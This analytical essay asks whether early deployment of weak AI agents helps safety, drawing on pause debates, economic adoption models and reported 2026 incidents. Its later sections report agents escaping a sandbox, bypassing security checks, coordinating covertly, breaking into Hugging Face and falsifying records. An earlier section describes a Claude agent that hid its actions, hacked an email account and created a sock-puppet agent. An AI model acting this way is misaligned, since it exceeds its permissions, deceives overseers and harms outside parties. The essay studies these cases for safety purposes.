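Christiano's second reason for tolerating better agents was that he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He pictured software splitting a task into steps that people can understand, and a language model carrying out each step in a way a person would approve of. The developer would not have to define a measurable goal, so the agent would have little opportunity for *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted. He wrote that agents might reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking appeared, and that even the models of 2023 would avoid a plan that people considered unacceptable.

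Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that Christiano was describing one particular kind of agent, and that AutoGPT did not work. He expected developers to train agents end to end, by letting a model attempt whole tasks in complicated environments and reinforcing whatever succeeded. He thought this was among the worst ways to build agents if people wanted to inspect and align them. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would affect performance marginally at most, and probably less than RLHF had.

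Habryka was right about the training. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach its o1 model, released in 2024, to reason before answering. It trained its deep research agent, released in February 2025, end to end on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. Christiano's recent advice reflects the change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to both reinforcement learning and the initial training on large amounts of data.

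Some of Christiano's other expectations held up better. He had offered to bet that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools. He also expected that end-to-end training would still produce agents that break tasks into understandable pieces and use software made for people. Claude Code, which edits ordinary files and runs ordinary commands, fits that description. But he called such reasoning only "superficially" comprehensible. An agent that developers reward for results can write readable steps and still learn to take actions that no overseer would accept. He preferred training in which an overseer judges each action on its merits, whatever its consequences.

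The prediction about reward hacking fared worst. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes tampered with the code that scored it, when the best public agents had a time horizon of an hour or two. In November 2026 Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the two warned that training encourages a model to get a high score and does not teach it to genuinely help people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

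Christiano's main example came from an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and broke into a maintainer's email. It also created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. This may not strictly count as reward hacking, since the agent was pursuing the task it had been set. But it chose a plan that any human overseer would have rejected, and in 2023 Christiano had expected language models to avoid such plans.

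According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano believes fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Is agent work still neglected?

Christiano said in 2023 that he would be ambivalent about speeding up agents even if they had no safety advantage, because of the overhang alone. That position depends on agent work being underfunded, which it no longer is. Claude Code, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are among their companies' most prominent products, and model developers also train their models to act as agents. Much of what a company spends on either models or agents therefore also pays for the other. Companies do not usually publish separate figures, but it is no longer believable that they spend millions on agents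 and billions on models.

By Christiano's reasoning, the clawback on agent work, *c*, should have fallen to around zero as funding arrived. If *c* is zero, the net effect is −1, however valuable later days are.

Agents may still be neglected in a few fields, since Anthropic's records from early 2026 showed little agent use in any single field outside programming. Christiano counted the work of adapting agents to particular fields as part of the clawback, so a company that builds an agent for hospital scheduling may still be using up easy gains that others would later find all at once. This argument could justify some specialised products, but it is much weaker than the general one he made in 2023.

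### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

If neglecting or restraining a technology regularly led to sudden progress later, the history of technology should contain examples. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which an outside event, such as a war or a ban, had interrupted steady progress, the technology's main inputs had kept improving, and rapid growth had then returned the technology to its old trend. He went through several hundred graphs from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, and found no examples.

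Land speed records came closest. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and apart from a new record in 1947, progress did not really resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963 and two years of very fast progress followed, but the records did not quite return to the earlier trend and soon stalled again.

This case supports part of Christiano's argument. Few people were investing in record-breaking cars while jet engines improved elsewhere, and speeds jumped when someone put one in a car. Heninger noted that if the technology had been more important, someone might have done this earlier and progress would have been smoother. But this also suggests that valuable technologies do not stay neglected for long, and companies clearly consider agents valuable.

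In two other candidate cases, the pause came from the technology itself. The capacity of optical cables levelled off and then caught up with its trend because one new generation of cable needed three technical changes at the same time. Particle accelerators progressed in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Heninger also considered Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. He could not find usable data on production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

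When Heninger posted the study on LessWrong, a reader suggested the naval treaties that limited warships between the world wars as an example of an overhang. The reader calculated that American aircraft carrier strength, with small carriers counted at 30%, grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger investigated and found something like an overhang for the United States, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval historian then persuaded him that the tonnage figures were unreliable and sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. It is also doubtful that the treaties caused the growth, because a country at war with Japan would have built many carriers anyway.

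Heninger suggested several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After the moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974, scientists returned to work under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the moratorium. A ban also discourages investors and students, who may not come back when it ends. Finally, a technology's inputs may stop improving if a ban removes an important source of demand. Racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engine development did not slow without them, whereas AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips.

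A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason not to treat Heninger's result as a forecast. He himself concluded only that an overhang after a pause is possible but should not be the default expectation. Moreover, he looked at technologies that an outside event had interrupted, so his result is only indirect evidence about agent work that companies neglected.

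### Would a pause in AI training store up a jump?

The same question arises in the debate over whether AI companies should pause training larger models. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman defined an overhang as the amount of progress that leading companies could make in a short time if they chose to and nobody stopped them, mainly by using more computing power for training. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that capabilities might jump almost overnight when a pause ends, and that longer pauses would make this worse.

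*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, disputes how quickly AI progress would rebound after a pause. It argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, research, supporting software and new staff at the same time. Companies would have to rebuild all of these afterwards, and some of the work has to happen in a fixed order. Catching up could then take as long as the final period of gradual progress would have taken without a pause, in which case researchers would have just as much time with advanced models.

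One commenter on the essay estimated the jump after a three-year pause. Three generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times as much computing power for the same money. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64. If companies were also willing to double their spending every year, that would contribute a factor of eight, for a combined increase of about 32,000 times.

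The hardware figure is too high, because Nvidia's generations of graphics cards have come at least two years apart. At two years per generation, hardware would improve about eightfold in three years, which reduces the total to about 4,000. If the pause also stopped research on algorithms and kept budgets flat, only the factor of eight would remain. The size of the jump after the pause therefore depends mostly on whether algorithm research and budget growth continue during it.

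Politics may favour the kind of pause that leads to the largest jump in capability when it ends. *We're not ready* raises the concern that a campaign for a full pause might lead to a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves companies free to improve algorithms, refine existing models and build more data centres. Commenters on the overhang essay also pointed out that people would keep using existing models, so chipmakers would keep most of their customers. Wide deployment of agents makes this more likely, because companies need more chips to run agents as society relies on them more. Those chips would be available for training when the pause ended.

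Some opponents of a pause make the opposite prediction. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that current progress depends on investment momentum, and that a pause would probably break it and cause an AI winter, a long period of low funding. This matches Heninger's point about discouraged investors. A pause could conceivably lead to a jump or a long slump, but not both at once, so people who use both arguments against a pause should say which they expect.

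Recent modelling shows that the effect of a pause depends heavily on what stops. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. Research continues during the six weeks, so about 94% of the lost time is recovered. This resembles a very high clawback in reverse, although it applies to a single training run and not to AI progress as a whole.

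A rule that applies to every new model slows progress more. Lifland estimated that making developers wait 14 days before using each new model to improve later ones, throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

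Christiano supports a pause in 2026 for a different reason. He says companies should stop improving their algorithms "right now" because they cannot keep them secret. Constantin reports that he believes an adversary could steal American developers' models or methods and race ahead if those developers later slowed down for safety, and that fixing the security would take months, possibly a year. This also undermines the arithmetic of 2023, because slower progress later is of little use to cautious developers if a thief can take what they have built and continue without them.

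Some plans would separate work on agents from work on the models underneath them. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends one version in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), in which a single company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. Such a company could keep improving and selling agents based on its existing models, which is close to the combination Christiano favoured in 2023. The public would gain experience with agents while the company's strongest model stayed the same, though its rivals' models and the world's supply of chips would keep growing.

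## When is it better to learn by using a technology than by waiting?

A delay makes people safer only if they learn or prepare something during it. Some harms become clearer with time, even if few or no people use the technology. For instance, researchers can test whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page before it has any customers. Economists call this *learning by waiting*. Other harms show up only when many people use the technology, such as any loss of training for junior staff once most firms give junior work to agents. Discovering these harms through use is called *learning by doing*.

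Since 2023 economists have built several models of how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. These models deal with AI in general rather than with agents. Their results range from waiting for decades to adopting at once, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn and whether people can reverse adoption.

### If harms come to light with time

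In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for adopting new technologies slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one whose productivity grows faster but which may have a disastrous flaw. Any flaw comes to light at a random date and from then on does damage in every sector that uses the technology, in proportion to how productive the technology has become. Some sectors can then switch back, but others cannot. Their example of the latter is secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that these harm learning.

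The date when a flaw would appear does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so each year without a disaster is evidence against a flaw that nobody had to take a risk to get. In one numerical example, the probability of a flaw starts at 20%, and a flaw would take 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes's rule, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 uneventful years and about 3% after 40.

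A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a flawed technology. That loss is the current probability of a flaw multiplied by the rate at which a flaw would appear (here 5% a year), the chance that the sector cannot switch back (here one half) and the long-run damage from being stuck. As the probability of a flaw falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one, more sectors should switch, beginning with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption should therefore be gradual, usually speeding up towards the end.

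Adoption can also be very slow. Acemoglu and Lensman assume damage of between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60, because a more productive technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and much of its value lies so far in the future that a few years' delay loses relatively little of that value. The first sectors still switch sooner to the faster technology, after about nine years by their formula, compared with about 18 for the slower one, because it soon offers larger gains. The riskier sectors wait longer to adopt the faster technology than they would the slower one.

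The result reverses when the harm in a sector is less than what the technology produces there. Faster growth is then a reason to adopt sooner. The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, so it doesn't apply if AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year.

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is weakest for agents where it assumes that the warning arrives regardless of use. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is true of some misuses, but others, such as tricking an agent into paying a forged invoice, can happen only once the agent has users. They acknowledge that early adoption might raise the risks or help people learn about them, and that such learning could justify experiments in a few sectors.

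### If harms show only in use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) assumes that people discover a harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods. In each one, a planner acting for society chooses how much of the possible use to allow, from none to all. Full use for one period brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, also does harm *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner does not know whether the technology is harmful, and assigns a probability *m* that it is.

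If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the first period equals *x*, the share of possible use that the planner allowed, so full use would show for certain whether it is harmful. Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4, and a payoff in the second period is worth 0.9 times the same payoff in the first.

If the planner could learn nothing, each period of full use would be worth 1 − 4*m* on average. This is positive when *m* is below 0.25, so the planner should adopt fully below that value and not at all above it.

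Now suppose that the planner can learn and that adoption is reversible. Full use in the first period is again worth 1 − 4*m*. If the technology proves harmful, the planner withdraws it and the second period is worth nothing. If it proves harmless, which has probability 1 − *m*, the second period is worth 1. The total is

(1 − 4*m*) + 0.9(1 − *m*) = 1.9 − 4.9*m*,

which is positive up to an *m* of about 0.39. At 0.30, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. Someone who would have refused the technology if there were nothing to learn should now adopt it everywhere. A smaller trial does worse in this version. A very small one teaches too little to change the later decision, and beyond that point each extra user adds more in information than in expected harm.

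If adoption is irreversible, a warning comes too late for the people who produced it. The planner can only keep out those who have not started, a share of 1 − *x*. The total is then

(*x* + 0.9)(1 − 4*m*) + 2.7*m* · *x*(1 − *x*).

The first part is the value of allowing a share *x* now and everyone later, whatever early use reveals, and the second is the value of the warning. The technology is harmful with probability *m*. If it is harmful, use reveals this with probability *x*, and the warning then prevents a net harm of 3, or 2.7 after discounting, for each person who has not yet adopted it. If everyone adopts at once, use is certain to reveal any harm, but the warning comes too late to protect anyone.

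The best share comes from setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero, which gives *x* = 1/2 + (1 − 4*m*)/(5.4*m*). This reaches 1 when *m* is about 0.15, so full adoption is right only below that. At an *m* of 0.20 the planner should allow about 69% of possible use, and at 0.25 exactly half. Above 0.25 the first part of the total is negative, so the planner also has to consider staying out altogether, which is worth zero. A partial release remains better until *m* reaches about 0.29, where the best share is about 41%. Beyond that it drops straight to nothing. (Two of the cut-offs printed in Gans's 2024 draft do not follow from its own payoffs. A sign error turns 0.39 into 0.61, and another formula gives 0.33 instead of 0.29.)

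Many real cases lie between the two extremes. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that half of the sectors would be stuck with the technology. If half of the early use in Gans's model can likewise be withdrawn after a warning, the last term of the total becomes 2.7*m* · *x*(1 − *x*/2), and the cut-offs fall between those for the two extremes.

| Early use that can be withdrawn | Adopt fully | Adopt partly | Do not adopt |
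|---|---|---|---|
| All | *m* up to 0.39 | never | *m* above 0.39 |
| Half | *m* up to 0.25 | *m* from 0.25 to 0.31 | *m* above 0.31 |
| None | *m* up to 0.15 | *m* from 0.15 to 0.29 | *m* above 0.29 |

Take three planners who all put the probability of harm at 0.30 and agree about its size. The one who can withdraw everything should adopt fully. The one who can withdraw half should allow about 75% of possible use, and the one who can withdraw nothing should refuse. Reversibility therefore decides the matter over a range of probabilities where reasonable people might well find themselves. (How reversible the use of agents is in practice is an empirical matter, which depends on how dependent people become.)

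Learning by doing can also favour slower adoption. If adoption is irreversible and *m* is 0.20, the planner should adopt less than if there were nothing to learn, because people who have not yet adopted stay safe if the warning comes. If *m* is 0.27, the planner should adopt more, because a partial release might show that the technology is safe. Gans describes this as a difference between optimists, who should become more cautious when they can learn, and pessimists, who have a reason to try the technology.

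### Fixing the harm instead of withdrawing

In this model, the planner can respond to a warning only by reducing use. Supporters of early deployment usually expect people to fix what went wrong and keep using the technology, as when banks start holding payments made by agents.

The ability to repair harm can substitute for the ability to withdraw a technology. Suppose nobody can withdraw, but a warning lets society cut the harm in the second period from 4 to 0.5, which makes the technology worth keeping. Full adoption is then worth 1.9 − 4.45*m*, so it is justified up to an *m* of about 0.43, slightly above the cut-off for reversible adoption without repair. Lock-in is therefore much less of a problem for harms that people know how to fix, provided they act quickly. One of the main factual questions in the dispute is whether institutions do adapt in response to exposure.

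If defences cut the harm from 4 to 2 before anyone adopts the technology, the planner can accept an *m* of up to 0.5 without learning anything. The value of a warning also falls by two-thirds, because there is less harm left to avoid. Gans concludes that when harms appear only in use, investing in defences is a substitute for adopting early to learn.

### How good does a laboratory have to be?

Gans calls learning by waiting "lab learning", and his payoffs also show how likely a laboratory must be to detect a harm for waiting to be better than early use. If *m* is again 0.30 and adoption is reversible, full use from the start is worth 0.43. The alternative is to wait one period while a laboratory looks for the harm, then adopt if it finds nothing. Waiting is better if the laboratory has at least a 75% chance of detecting the harm. If adoption is irreversible, early use is not worthwhile at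 this value of *m*, but waiting and then adopting is worthwhile if the laboratory has a detection chance of just over 22%.

Gans expects laboratory tests to work well where test conditions resemble conditions in use, as with medicines and building materials, and badly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, generative AI may at first demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but may later give them personal tuition. A laboratory test would show the direct effect but could miss how schools and students adjust.

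Some harms from agents can be measured in tests, while others are hard to predict before agents are widely used. Testers can send an agent a thousand forged invoices and count how many it pays, but they can't easily find out what fraudsters will invent once thousands of firms let agents pay bills. The 75% figure is therefore plausible for some harms and unrealistic for others, so a single rule for all uses of agents would fit badly.

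*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work in Economic Policy, the journal that published it, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning during it, and that if people cannot learn then, they should push forward unless they are really worried. That is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes a delay without saying what it is for. But a pause can also give people time to build defences, even if nobody learns anything new about the harm. The exception for people who are "really worried" also covers many of those who want a pause.

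### How much use does a warning take?

Gans assumes that the chance of a warning rises in proportion to use, so a release to 1% of users has a 1% chance of revealing the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first users are the most informative. In their model, a test on a large enough number of users is certain to give an answer. The chance that a smaller test gives one is its size as a fraction of that number, raised to a power below one. If the power is one half, a test on a hundredth of that number has a 10% chance of giving an answer, and a test on a quarter of it has a 50% chance.

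The same square-root rule also changes how widely to deploy in Gans's irreversible version. If full use is still needed for certainty, the best release at an *m* of 0.20 falls from 69% to 51% of possible use. At 0.30, where the planner previously released nothing, a release to about 25% becomes worthwhile. Because planners learn more from a small release under this rule, optimists can involve fewer people and pessimists have a reason to run a trial.

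Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles favour a two-stage rule. A regulator allows immediate release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms to everyone. Otherwise the regulator limits the developer to a test on a set number of users, then either approves the system or orders it withdrawn. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a voluntary test of this kind.

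Without regulation, a developer in the model would test on too many people and release too often, because it bears little of the harm to others and tends to be optimistic. Making the developer pay for the damage solves the problem only if it agrees with society about the risk, since an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax could correct for this optimism if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but optimists would pay more tax, so developers would pretend to be pessimists. A limit on the number of users works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

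Guerreiro and colleagues also find that testing is useless when release is irreversible. They get this result because they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so nothing learned in the first can matter. Gans's version is more helpful here, because people who have not adopted the technology can still stay out. For example, a bank that can no longer do without its agents can be a useful warning to banks that have not started using them.

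In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Individual firms may also have reasons to run limited trials. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. Faster progress can make full deployment less attractive, because a system installed today may capture only part of later improvements, while a pilot builds skills that the firm can use with later systems. Tewari is an investor, and the model has not been fitted to data. It also covers only what the firm itself learns, and the public learns nothing from a failed pilot if the firm does not disclose it.

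The assumption about early users matters as much as the one about reversibility, and it could be wrong in the other direction. Some harms, such as a cascade of errors among many firms' agents, may occur only at scale. A small trial would almost never reveal them, and by the time they appeared, most people would already have adopted the technology. Where this is true and adoption is irreversible, learning by doing offers very little benefit.

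### Both kinds of learning at once

People normally learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Information improves with both scale and time. The two can interact, since some side effects may become visible only after people have used the technology for years. One of these could be the loss of skills among people who delegate to agents, which neither a month of very wide use nor ten years of waiting without use would reveal.

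The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains more if things go well or suffers less if they go badly. It may also know things the regulator does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an *adaptive speed limit* gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm has learned and however much risk it is willing to take. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it were in charge and had only its own information, and it forbids the firm to go further. It adjusts the limit as new information arrives.

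The firm may choose to stay below the cap. If it does so despite liking risk more than society does, it must have learned something discouraging or expect to learn more soon, so society also gains from its restraint. This is why the policy provably does no worse, on average, than if the regulator had steered the technology itself. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never want to abandon halfway through. A policy that also rewards the firm for reaching the cap can give the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later do better to drop the reward so that a firm with doubts is free to stop early.

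The theorem does not settle whether early deployment is wise, because the right cap depends on what the regulator believes about the harm and about how people learn. A regulator who thinks people learn only through use would set a high cap early, while one who expects them to learn as time passes would set a low one. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should decide it and how to enforce it. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models looks premature in hindsight, since stronger systems had not caused significant harm by mid-2026 and scaling had taught people a great deal.

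Their model gives a reason to control the pace of deployment instead of choosing between release and delay. In an extension of the model, a harmful technology can become safe as people build institutions or find technical solutions, but this happens more slowly when the technology is already in wide use. This gives waiting a second advantage, even for harms that people would discover only through use.

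### What the models leave out

None of these models suits a harm that would make it impossible to withdraw the technology and continue. In Gans's reversible version, a planner who discovers the harm loses 4, withdraws and continues. If the harm were 1,000 times the benefit, full adoption would be justified only when the probability of harm, *m*, was below about 0.19%, compared with 0.10% if the planner could learn nothing. With two periods and this discount factor, learning never doubles the probability of harm that the planner should accept, however large the harm is. The case for adoption would be weaker still if a catastrophe destroyed the ability to withdraw. Economic Policy's summary accordingly limits the argument for slowing down to risks that are not existential. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that extra output compensates for damage at a constant rate, which makes little sense for human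 extinction.

Trusted weak agents are supposed to avoid this difficulty by letting people learn from a version that cannot do catastrophic harm. But each model has only one technology, which is either harmful or not, so whatever the planner learns about it early remains true later. To represent the argument for weak agents, a model would need a weak technology and a strong one, with some chance that a lesson about the first also holds for the second.

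*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) comes closer to this by assuming that safety knowledge loses value as AI becomes more capable. In its model, a developer must choose when to take one extra pause to learn. A late pause produces knowledge that is fresher when the strongest models arrive, but it leaves the earlier stages unprotected, and the pause itself is more dangerous because the models that exist by then are stronger. If research is equally productive throughout and all of its lessons carry over, it is best to learn first. Waiting is better only when stronger models make the research more productive and early knowledge would have faded. Christiano gave later days a higher value because he expected research to become more productive in this way, but his formula had no term for the danger that people face in the meantime.

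The models also leave out the possibility that use makes the technology stronger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, its quality grows at a fixed rate however many sectors adopt it, and in Gans's it does not change. If early customers pay for the development of a more dangerous successor, the planner should count that as a loss from early use. Suppose full use in the first period causes this loss whether or not the current version is harmful. If the loss is 0.5, or half of one period's benefit, the cut-off for reversible adoption falls from 0.39 to about 0.29. A fairly modest loss of about 0.68 cancels the whole advantage of learning by doing in this example, because it returns the cut-off to 0.25, its value without any learning.

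The models also leave out rival developers. Gans considers a single planner, and Guerreiro and colleagues consider one developer in one country. Gans points out that when countries can learn from one another's adoption, they tend to experiment too little, because each would prefer the others to go first. A country that waits while its neighbours deploy agents learns from their failures, although it may still suffer any harm that crosses borders.

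Competition between companies also affects whether adoption can be reversed. The planner in Gans's model withdraws a harmful technology for everyone at once, but a company that withdraws its agent alone loses its customers to a rival, and most of the harm continues. Even when each user could easily stop, adoption may be irreversible for the market as a whole unless the developers or a government can make all users stop together.

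## Do lessons from weak agents hold for stronger ones?

The case for deploying weak agents early depends on whether lessons from one model's failures make the next model safer. That takes five steps after a failure: someone notices it, someone works out the cause, engineers find a fix, the fix works on later models, and other developers hear about it and act. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of failures would complete all five (0.8⁵ is 0.33).

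In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of two sets of failures by its own agents. The accounts give a fairly close view of where learning works and where it fails. All of the agents worked inside the company, and some ran on models stronger than any it had released. The accounts are therefore better evidence about learning from limited internal use than about learning from weak agents used by the public.

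### A long-running model in limited use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. In May, OpenAI had announced that the model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When staff began using it on a limited, monitored basis, it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not detected.

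In one case, OpenAI ran the model on a public benchmark where entrants compete to train a small language model in the fewest steps, and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions ask entrants to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its *sandbox*, the isolated environment supposed to block outside access, and submitted its results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around it and told the user that it was doing so.

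Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped at such a barrier and went back to the user. They stayed inside their sandboxes partly because they lacked persistence, so it would have been wrong to predict from their behavior that this model would too.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

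OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. That judgment is debatable in at least one case, where the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

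OpenAI regards this as a success for iterative deployment, and it mostly was one. Staff noticed the failures, found a plausible cause and made changes that seem to have helped. But they checked the changes on the same model and in situations they already knew about, so the episode does not show whether they would work on a stronger model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit flaws in software. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI has not made clear whether the research model is the one in its 20 July account.

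The order of events comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a server that is only meant to supply software |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team sees this and sees an agent using the server as a message board |
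| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. Staff discover that agents have taken control of it, and close the flaws they know about |
| 7–8 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
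| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems leads staff to connect them with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI had more than six weeks of warning. People at the company noticed something wrong in late May, late June and early July, but what they knew did not reach everyone who needed it. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that a message board existed or why it mattered. Their repairs dealt with a security problem in one piece of software but did not change the models' tendency to look for such openings. Agents found new openings within about a day after the evaluations resumed.

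The delay probably made the behaviour worse. The research model did part of its training while the first message board was available, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this kind of unauthorised communication. If nobody corrects a failure during training, the model may learn to repeat it.

In its first statement on the break-in, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had deliberately left the safeguards from the 20 July account switched off, because the evaluation was meant to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI later estimated that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, a kind of monitoring it already used on most internal coding work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. So even within one company, a lesson can fail to spread from the staff who run agents for everyday work to the staff who test them.

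GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack is especially relevant to early deployment because customers had been using the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems can fall more than a hundredfold with these protections, so customers could learn very little about how Sol would behave without them. People who get used to a public agent may credit the model for good behavior that comes from its restrictions.

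### Why did the agents do it?

Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

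OpenAI first explained the agents' attack on another company as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Many agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. They had worked out the expected answers within hours but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

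The explanation matters because it determines the fix. A developer that believed the agents were after the solutions might simply store them more securely, which would have done little here. METR's account suggests that developers should worry more about impossible tasks and about models that never give up. OpenAI's own figures support this. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. The company now trains models to report a broken task or stop. (It still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the attack, so the two accounts do not fully agree.)

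METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, since both were outside the agreed scope. It also could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

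Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because agents had falsified records of actions in at least 7% of the transcripts. The experiments were small and the false records were easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they meant to fool the scorer, not people. But diagnosis may become harder as agents improve, because they will produce more material and be better at altering it, and people will depend more on other models to read it.

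### Did the fixes work on later models?

OpenAI based a test on the break-in. It placed tempting targets in the simulated systems around the hardest ExploitGym tasks and recorded whether a model went after them instead of doing its task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave figures of 48% for Sol and zero for Astra in what appears to be the same test.

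This is the best evidence in either case that a lesson can carry over to a stronger model. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI knew about this failure and had increased its training against the behaviour behind it. A model may also leave the targets alone because it recognises that it is being tested. The result is stronger evidence about whether Astra would repeat the July attack than about whether it would do something equally bad that nobody has thought to test.

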